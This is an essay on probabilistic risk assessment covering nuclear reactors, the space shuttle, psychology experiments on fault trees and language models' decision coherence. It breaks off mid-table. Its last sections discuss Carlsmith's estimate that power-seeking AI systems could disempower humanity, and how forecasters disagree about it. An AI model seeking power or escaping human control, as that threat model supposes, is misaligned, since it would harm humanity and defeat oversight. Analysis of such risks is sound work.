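Nuclear reactors and the space shuttle give a better test of risk estimates than colliders do, because engineers predicted how often both would fail and both have had accidents. Most of the predictions came from probabilistic risk assessment, which combines event trees and fault trees.

### How engineers estimate accident rates

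Suppose a cooling pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years. The emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and if it fails, the core melts. After a melt, the containment (the strong building around the reactor) fails to hold in the radioactive material 1 time in 10. To find how often each outcome happens, analysts multiply the numbers along its path in the event tree:

```
pipe breaks (once in 1,000 years)
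 +-- cooling works (99%) ------------- no melt: once in 1,010 years
 +-- cooling fails (1%)
      +-- containment holds (90%) ---- melt, no release: once in 111,000 years
      +-- containment fails (10%) ---- melt and release: once in 1,000,000 years
```

A real assessment adds up the results of many such trees, one for each way an accident can start. Each percentage must also assume that the earlier events in its tree have happened. The 10% is the chance that the containment fails once the core has melted, which may be much higher than its chance of failing on an ordinary day.

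Many of these failures have never happened, so engineers can't simply count them. They use fault trees to break each one down into failures of parts that they do have data for. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, either of which could cool the core alone, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 in 10,000. (When any one of several faults would be enough to cause the failure, analysts add the probabilities instead, which is accurate enough if they are small.)

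But a flood or a maintenance mistake can disable both pumps at once. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a shared cause, both pumps fail from that cause 0.1% of the time. Separate causes disable both at once about another 0.008% of the time (0.9% × 0.9%). The total is 0.108%, about 11 times the figure for independent pumps.

Boyer (2017) works through a similar example for NASA in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*. Each valve fails one time in 1,000, and 4.7% of the failures come from a shared cause. Two valves then fail together 48 times as often as they would if they were independent. Adding a third valve would make it a thousand times less likely that all the valves fail if they were independent, but it cuts that risk by less than half when the shared cause is included.

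### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full assessment of this kind, the Reactor Safety Study or WASH-1400, in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team that drew event trees and fault trees for two American plants of different designs. They filled in the trees with data on pumps, valves, pipes and human error, then modelled how far radioactive material would spread and how many people it would harm. They estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The report's summary compared the danger to the public from 100 plants with the danger from meteorites.

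After the study drew heavy criticism, the Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In 1978 the group praised the method and wanted regulators to use it more, but found that the study's margins of error were much too narrow. The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They also thought the summary described the report poorly. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable, though it did not reject the method.

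Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve opened and stuck open, letting coolant escape, but a light in the control room made it look closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment held and little radiation escaped.

Rasmussen's team had broadly foreseen this kind of accident. They had found that small leaks, stuck valves and human error were more dangerous overall than the sudden break of a very large pipe, which had been regulators' main concern. But according to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, the team's estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling did not allow for inadequate instruments in the control room. Boyer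 says the study went unused until the accident, when it gave engineers insights they could not easily have found in any other way. All commercial nuclear plants in the United States now use probabilistic risk assessment.

### Counting core melts

By the end of 2012, commercial reactors around the world had run for 15,080 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents in that time: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate that Rasmussen's team predicted. The first two happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the prediction.

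If the true rate were one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more such accidents in 15,080 reactor-years would be only 4%. This is fairly strong evidence that the prediction was too low for the world's reactors. But Rasmussen's team were estimating the risk of American plants, which had one commercial core melt in roughly 4,000 reactor-years. That is much less surprising, since the chance of at least one at the predicted rate is about 18%.

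Other analysts get different rates. Rose and Sweeting (2016) calculated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. *General Conclusions*, a chapter in a book on nuclear accidents, puts the figure much higher, at 11 melts in 14,400 reactor-years. The most recent of these counts is in Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*, which includes any accident that damaged a core:

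| Count | Accidents or melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues (to 2012) | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 |
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Visualizing Energy (to 2021) | 10 | Over 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

The rates differ mainly because analysts make different choices about what to count, such as whether to include partial melts and early experimental reactors. Three cores melted at Fukushima after a single tsunami knocked out the power for cooling them, and Benjamin and colleagues and Visualizing Energy both count this as one accident. Rasmussen's prediction was for each reactor, so it might be fairer to count three. That would raise Benjamin and colleagues' rate to one in 3,000, but the two extra melts add little information because they had the same cause.

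The International Atomic Energy Agency has no public list of nuclear accidents, so Rose and Sweeting used lists from the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. They found little or no sign that the industry had learned from past accidents, depending on the list.

The industry replies that a single worldwide rate mixes very different reactors. Chernobyl's reactor could surge in power as it lost cooling water, and it lacked the kind of containment Western plants have. Operators have also improved their plants after each major accident, for example by redesigning control rooms after Three Mile Island. World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* describes the industry as "very successful" at avoiding severe accidents over more than 18,500 reactor-years. Visualizing Energy also considers today's risk significantly lower than one in 1,900.

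Reactors ran for about 4,700 reactor-years between the Fukushima accident and the end of 2021 without another core melt, which gives some support to the view that they have become safer. If the rate were still one core melt per 1,900 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that period would be about 8%. But the chance would be 39% at one per 5,000 and 79% at one per 20,000, so it is hard to say how much the risk has fallen. Excluding past accidents because engineers have fixed their causes makes the record look better than it should, since the next accident may have a cause that nobody has fixed.

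Predictions for newer reactors are almost impossible to check. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites manufacturers' estimates of one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for one design and one in two million for another. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1.6 million would take about 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident, or more than 10,000 years if all of the world's roughly 450 reactors were of that design. A few decades without an accident would therefore do little to confirm the estimate, though a single core melt in that time would be strong evidence against it.

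Expected harm also depends on how severe accidents are, which a count of core melts can largely miss. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) found that accidents were becoming less frequent but more severe. It estimated that accidents cost, on average, about as much each year as building a new plant. For 388 operating reactors, it estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years.

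### NASA's estimates for the shuttle

During the Apollo programme, a NASA risk assessment put the chance of success at less than 5%. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the head of the agency feared the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Apollo later landed six crews on the Moon and lost nobody in space, which seemed to show that NASA could do without such calculations. Jones argues that the engineers succeeded because they knew how dangerous the missions were and worked very hard to make them safer. If so, the estimate may have been reasonable at the time, even though it later looked absurd.

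NASA then designed the space shuttle without a full risk assessment. The shuttle *Challenger* broke up on the programme's 25th flight, in January 1986, after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of its solid-fuel rocket boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

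The record of earlier rockets pointed to a much higher risk. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable estimate for mature designs, and that careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle needed two boosters to work, which doubled the risk. NASA officials argued that these figures did not apply because the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

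NASA had also treated warnings as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, in one case to a third of their radius. In a test, an O-ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that engineers had not designed the rings to erode and did not understand why they eroded, so they could not rule out deeper erosion on the next flight.

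NASA had some pessimistic figures before *Challenger*, although Jones's title blames the disaster on the lack of risk analysis. In 1983 an outside analyst estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 35. Jones describes how NASA disregarded a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40 and assumed 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. More analysis would have helped only if managers had been willing to accept the results.

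After the accident, the National Research Council urged NASA to use quantitative methods more, according to *Space Shuttle*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. NASA estimated the risk at 1 in 131 in 1995 and 1 in 234 in 1998. In 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth because foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Assessments of the risk between 2003 and 2010 ranged from 1 in 61 to 1 in 90.

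Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA analysts used their latest model to estimate the risk of each earlier flight. They put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, according to a *Florida Today* report relayed in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011). By 2011 the risk had fallen to about 1 in 90.

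*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the shuttle's risk fell little over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main dangers. Large improvements came only after events such as the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, however, more debris hit the shuttle and the estimated chance of losing the crew rose by about 80%.

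### What two losses in 135 flights can show

The shuttle flew 135 times and NASA lost two of them, or 1 in 67.5. If every flight had carried the same risk, the 95% confidence interval for that risk would run from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. A different way to use the same record is to ask how likely two or more losses would have been under each of the estimates from before *Challenger*:

| Estimated risk per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
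|---|---|
| 1 in 35 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |

The managers' estimate was clearly wrong, and even 1 in 1,000 is hard to defend. But we can't tell from the record whether 1 in 35 or 1 in 100 was the better estimate. NASA's engineers may have been right about the average risk over the whole programme but badly underestimated the risk of the early flights.

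The estimates of 1 in 9 and 1 in 10 for those flights are also hard to check. If they are correct, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without a loss, but that is not low enough to rule them out. The analysts already knew which parts had failed, which may have led them to overestimate how likely those failures had been.

In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues estimated the risk of losing a shuttle on a flight at 1 in 85, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. They wrote that this agreed closely with the record of two losses in 129 flights so far. The agreement is weak evidence for the model, because its developers had learned from both accidents. They were also comparing the risk of an improved shuttle with an average that included the much more dangerous early flights. Their range is far narrower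 than the flight record alone could justify, so it depends on data about individual parts and on the model including all the important ways to lose a shuttle.

### Allowing for risks missing from the model

Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much such models leave out. They took NASA's later model of the shuttle and removed what engineers had learned from the two accidents. By this comparison, the full risk just before the *Challenger* flight was about five times what a detailed assessment could have found at the time. The missing risks were partly known. Engineers knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the shuttle, but they underestimated both dangers.

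Other rockets were also riskier in their early flights. For 19 launch systems introduced between 1957 and 1998, 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. The gap was largest for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure. It was small for the American Delta, which reused parts that had already proved reliable. For the rockets that Benjamin and colleagues examined most closely, the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights.

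From these cases they suggest how much risk to add to the result of a full assessment:

| System | Extra risk, as a multiple of the modelled risk |
|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | 0 |
| New system using familiar technology, with little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | About 1 |
| New technology under significant time pressure, but with safety ahead of cost | About 2 |
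| New technology under significant time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 |
| New technology under extreme time pressure, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Up to 9 |

If NASA will accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew, and the risk missing from the model is 4 times the modelled risk, then the modelled risk can be no more than 1 in 500. This method is a practical version of the "other" scenario that Kaplan and Garrick proposed. It estimates the missing risk from the record of similar projects rather than from the absence of accidents so far.

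The multiples are rough because they come from a few programmes and choosing between them takes judgment. Using them also means assuming that unmodelled risks rise and fall with modelled ones. Benjamin and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because many safety improvements protect against several dangers at once. After *Columbia*, for instance, astronauts began inspecting the shuttle in orbit for foam damage, which also helped them find damage from meteoroids and space junk. But if analysts underestimate the risks they know about, multiplying makes the allowance for unknown risks too small as well.

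An allowance of this size does not always change a decision. If the firm in the release example had left out risks four times as large as its 2% estimate, the chance of an unsafe system would be 10%. Releasing now would be worth −210, but releasing only after a pass would still be worth 46. If the omitted risks were nine times the estimate, the chance would be 20%, and releasing only after a pass would be worth 7, still narrowly the best option. These figures assume that the test is as good at catching the omitted risks as the known ones.

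NASA is still reluctant to give a single number when it has little data. Before the launch of Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon planned for April 2026, reporters repeatedly asked officials for the odds. Wall (2026), in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, quotes one of them, Lori Glaze, as replying, "I wouldn't actually put a number on it." John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said only that the chance of the mission not going as planned was probably between 1 in 50 and 1 in 2. Giving a wide range is more honest than giving a precise figure that nobody can support, but it does little to help people decide whether to fly.

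### Finding weak points

A risk assessment can be useful even if its total is wrong, because engineers can use it to decide what to fix first. If every estimate is five times too low, the order of the dangers stays the same. In the 2006 version of NASA's shuttle assessment, the greatest danger was debris hitting the shuttle during launch, with a 1 in 250 chance of causing its loss. By 2009 the estimate had fallen to 1 in 840. Hamlin and colleagues credit about half of the improvement to reduced foam loss and the rest to inspection and repair in orbit and crew rescue plans. They also found that about 40% of the remaining risk came from problems that astronauts might fix before returning to Earth, if they found them in time.

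Rankings can also keep engineers from spending money on the wrong problem. In an example from Boyer, a proposed design change would reduce dangers that account for less than 1% of the total risk and add a new way for the mission to fail. Two other dangers account for 20% of the risk, so the analysts recommend working on those instead.

But rankings don't help with dangers that analysts left out or badly underestimated. Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of the risk missing from estimates before *Challenger* to problems that the two accidents later revealed. A ranking made at the time would therefore have ranked the dangers that destroyed both shuttles too low.

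Honeycutt has similar doubts about NASA's current models, which rank meteoroids and space junk as the greatest danger to crews. He points out that both shuttle losses began with problems during launch. But two accidents are too few to show that the ranking is wrong. The 2009 assessment gave meteoroids and space junk a 1 in 277 chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight. At that rate, the chance of losing no shuttles to them in 135 flights was about 61%.

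## Experiments on how people and language models judge risks with trees

NASA's analysts left out or underestimated the dangers that destroyed two shuttles. Although nobody can rerun the shuttle programme with a better risk model, psychologists can remove branches from a tree and test whether people notice.

### The car that would not start

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment with a fault tree for a car that won't start. According to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), the full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh covered "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw one missing three of the main branches. All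 the students read in their instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students who saw the full tree blamed the starting system, ignition and mischief together for 39% of failures, and "other" for about 8%. Students who never saw those three branches should therefore have put about 47% under "other". They put 14% under "other" and spread most of the missing share over the branches they could see.

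| Group | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if they had allowed for the gap | Their actual "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience. They moved about 40% of the missing share to "other", compared with 16% and 28% for the two groups of students. Experience may have helped a little, but only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the smaller one, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

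The targets in the table come from other participants' answers, not from repair records, so the experiment measures how inconsistent people are rather than how far they are from the truth. But an inconsistency of this size would matter in a real assessment. Suppose a garage knows that battery, fuel and engine problems cause 100 failures a year, and uses the students' 14% to allow for all other causes. It would expect 116 failures in total, compared with 188 if it used 46.8%.

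In a second study, people who saw a tree with missing branches also thought that failures to start, from any cause, were less likely. Adding detail within a branch made little difference, but when one branch was split into two, people blamed the same set of problems for about 30% more failures. An analyst can therefore make a danger look more or less important just by changing how the tree is drawn.

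Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the missing share. People may not think of causes the tree leaves out. They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, so they count it under one they can see. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the tree's cover story, and separately watched people come up with causes and sort them into branches. Failing to think of causes was a problem throughout, and unclear categories made it worse. Trust in the tree explained none of the effect. If that is right, warning people that the tree may be incomplete will probably help less than having them list more causes themselves.

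### Longer lists and better stories

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general theory of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They suggested that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. If *s* is how much support a description brings to mind, the judged probability of a hypothesis H rather than an alternative A is

*s*(H) ÷ [*s*(H) + *s*(A)]

Suppose "death in an accident" has a support of 2 and "death from any other cause" has a support of 8. The judged probability of an accident is then 20%. If you replace "an accident" with "a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", people think of more examples. If this raises the support to 3, the judged probability becomes 3/11, or 27%, although the event is the same.

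To check that people weren't just taking a longer list as a hint from the experimenter, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The estimates still added up to more than 100%, even though a digit from a person's own phone number is no hint.

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) argues that random error could produce the same pattern. Suppose you judge how common something is by recalling cases, and you misclassify 5% of them. If its true share is *p*, your average estimate will be 0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), or 0.05 + 0.9*p*. For ten causes with a true share of 10% each, your estimates will average 14% each and add up to 140%. For two causes with a true share of 50% each, they will still add up to 100%, which fits the finding that people's estimates for two complementary events usually sum to about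 1. A longer list may correct an estimate that was too low if it reminds people of real causes, but if the increase in their estimates comes from noise, each new branch adds more error.

Detail that makes a story more specific can also mislead people. The conjunction fallacy is judging that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. In the best-known example, which *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reprints, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. People have to say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second because it sounds more like her, but it can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

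These effects can push a tree's total in opposite directions. Listing more alternative causes tends to raise it. When a disaster requires several steps in a row, people may overestimate its probability if they judge the whole story at once and underestimate it if they multiply many separate estimates. With the 5% error rate above, a step with a true probability of 90% gets an average estimate of 86%. The true probability of five such steps is 59%, but multiplying the estimates gives 47%. Critics of AI forecasts that multiply many steps have raised a similar concern.

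People make the opposite mistake when they start from the probability of one step and adjust too little for the rest. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, list this habit, called anchoring, as a possible reason people misjudge combined events. It makes a long chain of steps look too likely and a failure somewhere in a complex machine look too unlikely. If a machine has 100 independent parts that each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 63%.

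### When breaking a question into parts helps

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked people to estimate quantities such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970. Some guessed the answer directly, while others estimated several smaller quantities and combined them. Breaking the question up usually improved accuracy, especially when people knew almost nothing about the answer.

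MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed that experiment and a later one, and found that breaking the question up had helped on nine problems with extreme and very uncertain answers, but not on six others. They then ran new experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates, and breaking questions up again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016), a review of forecasting methods, lists 17 comparisons of this general approach. In the nine that gave a figure, the approach reduced errors by 35% on average.

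Arithmetic suggests why the gain from multiplying estimates depends on the question. Suppose you multiply three estimates, each typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.3. If they are all in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 8. Either result is better than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of 10, but worse than one that is wrong by a factor of 3. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* similarly warns about correlated errors.

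Bayes' rule is another way to build an estimate from parts. In *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, Burns and Pearl (1980) asked 107 engineering undergraduates questions such as whether they and their mothers had blue eyes. They then paid 58 graduate students to estimate the results. Some estimated how many blue-eyed students had blue-eyed mothers. Others estimated how many students with blue-eyed mothers had blue eyes, and Burns and Pearl used Bayes' rule to calculate the first figure from their answers. The direct and calculated estimates differed significantly in accuracy in only nine comparisons, and the calculated estimates were better in five of those. Burns and Pearl warned that splitting a simple question for the sake of it may give worse answers than unaided judgment.

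McNamee and Celona's advice to estimate a test's reliability separately from the starting probability is therefore safest when there are data for both. When people know a subject well from everyday life, their direct estimate may be just as good. Splitting an estimate into parts helped most when the quantity was extreme and uncertain, as the probability of a rare catastrophe is, but splitting that probability only helps if someone knows more about the parts than about the whole.

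### Language models choosing between gambles

Early language models made probability judgments that were incoherent in some of the same ways as people's, according to *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024). By 2025, some models were close to maximising expected value in simple games. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a game in which players bet on whether a coin is in a red or a blue box. The two highest-scoring models staked around 90% of their points regardless of how many boxes were each colour. This stake gives a high expected score, but when only six of the ten boxes are the same colour, it is far above the 20% that the Kelly criterion gives for someone betting their savings.

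In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 language models and 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with choices that maximise expected payoff. For leading conversational models the correlation was below 0.5, and their choices also changed with the order of the options and with whether the gamble involved gains or losses. The correlation for people was 0.14, but this is weak evidence about people in general, because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. They also used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the exact figures might change with a broader set.

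Newer models mostly follow expected value too. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with stakes of up to £12. Five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% when it had the lower. GPT-4o mini, a much older model, took the gamble more than half the time even when it had the lower expected value. When the two options had equal expected value, most models preferred the sure amount.

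People typically give a loss about twice the weight of an equal gain, but for these models the ratio was between 0.88 and 1.59. A model that trades on someone's behalf may therefore take risks that its user would refuse, the mismatch Paté-Cornell warned about. A model's choices in a coin toss for £12 also don't show how it would treat a small chance of ruin.

### Spelling out the calculation

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, came closest to testing whether an explicit tree helps. In one of their problems, a model must decide whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support counts as a loss of 100 and failing to prevent a dropout as a loss of 1,000, so offering support has the lower expected loss when the probability of dropout is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. If a model estimates that probability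 at 20% but doesn't offer support, its decision is inconsistent with its own estimate.

Yamin and colleagues tested six small models that can run on local hardware. When the models answered directly, they contradicted their own stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of their decisions. They also changed those probabilities when they saw the payoffs, although the evidence was the same. The researchers then told them to estimate the probability, match the payoffs to the actions and compare the expected values, which amounts to solving a two-branch tree. Three models then contradicted themselves only 5–8% of the time, but the others still did so 15–50% of the time.

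Training on worked calculations reduced the rate to below 2% for the three better models when the payoffs took a familiar form. With unfamiliar kinds of payoff, two of the three did worse than before training. Without training, the models' direct answers correctly identified which necessary costs, if any, were missing from a problem in only 11–43% of cases. After training to give short answers, all six models did so in at least 85%.

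These scores measure coherence, not accuracy. A model that put a 30% risk at 1% and acted accordingly would get full marks.

Larger models seem to act on their beliefs more reliably. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models about kidney disease, a game of hidden roles and the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. A single number representing the model's belief predicted most of the answers from the most capable models, but it predicted weaker models' answers much less well.

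But a model that solves a famous problem may fail on a variant of it. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use. Jev got the classic conjunction problem right in all 500 trials, but when they changed the details, it got the new version wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 such problems, it broke the conjunction rule in 54% of its responses. Jev may have learned the answer to the classic problem without learning the rule. Anyone who uses language models in place of human experts, as some cybersecurity risk researchers do, should therefore test them on unfamiliar problems.

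In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the options and outcomes. They did not ask the models to draw their own trees, so the results don't show whether a model would leave out the same branches that people do.

### Judging risks that nobody can check

Researchers can count mistakes in the laboratory because they know the answers. Slovic and his colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what the odds were that they had chosen correctly. When people gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90% of the time. Experts can be overconfident too. Seven well-known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

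The wording of a question can affect people's estimates of a risk as much as what they know. When people estimated how many of every 100,000 people with influenza die, their average answer was 393. Others were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated the number of deaths. Their answer was equivalent to 6 per 100,000. The true figure was about 1. The wording changed the estimate by a factor of more than 60, which is larger than the fortyfold range of probabilities over which testing first was the best option in the release example.

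A reactor engineer's estimate of one in a million isn't necessarily wrong by a similar factor, because engineers have failure records for many of the parts, while people guessing about influenza rely on memory. We also can't use the laboratory results to determine whether a particular estimate of a catastrophe is too high or too low. Missing branches lower the total and dividing a branch tends to raise it, and nobody can measure which error is larger without knowing the true risk.

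An organisation can still check its estimates for consistency without waiting for an accident. It could show one team its full tree and another team a version with a few major branches missing, as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein did with the car. If the second team assigns only slightly more probability to "other" than the first, the organisation should suspect that its allowance for dangers missing from the full tree is also too small.

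## Surveys and forecasts of the probability of an AI catastrophe

Engineers could compare their estimates for rockets and reactors with a record of failures, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes. Estimates of their probability therefore come from people's judgment, either of the outcome as a whole or of the steps that might lead to it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, multiplies the probabilities of six steps.

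### A chain of six premises

The report asks whether AI systems that humans have lost control of will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. It considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, make plans to reach objectives, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

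1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
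6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. The first four premises alone give a 13.5% chance of a trillion-dollar failure. Carlsmith gave the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, very far from the end of human control, and because the world might respond in time.

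Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the combined probability. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to above 10%. Anyone who now considers the first two premises settled would get about 10% by multiplying his original probabilities for the other four.

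Twelve reviewers gave their own estimates. Half put the chance of catastrophe below 3%, and a third put it at 12% or more. In 2023 the company Good Judgment published answers to the same questions from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The table compares the superforecasters' median answers with the original figures and with those of two reviewers, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad.

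| Premise | Original | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
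| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, enough to double their product, but much less worried about the rest. Replacing only his 40% for disempowerment with their 5% cuts the total from 5% to 0.6%. Carlsmith and the superforecasters therefore disagree mostly about whether people could stop AI systems that had already done great damage. The sixth premise also matters, but it is partly a question about what makes a future good, and skill at forecasting events such as elections doesn't help much in answering it.

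### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

In the table, the superforecasters' overall estimate is five times the product of their answers, and Kokotajlo's overall estimate is also well above the product of his. Some critics think this happens because multiplying the probabilities of many steps produces numbers that are too small.

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, discusses a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each one, and so about a 2% chance of the nomination. After Trump had cleared four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%. Yudkowsky blames three habits. People don't adjust their estimates for later steps enough when they imagine that the early ones have happened.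 They forget other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so adding steps always lowers the final probability.

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this to the six premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He points out that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, so six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. His own estimates came to 69% with six premises and 77% with three.

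Defenders reply that the multiplication is correct as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A small example shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose a catastrophe takes four steps, and there is a 20% chance that the problem is hard and an 80% chance that it is easy. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if the problem is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Before any step has happened, the probability of each one is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34%.

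| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the earlier steps | 34% | 34% | 34% | 34% | 1.3% |
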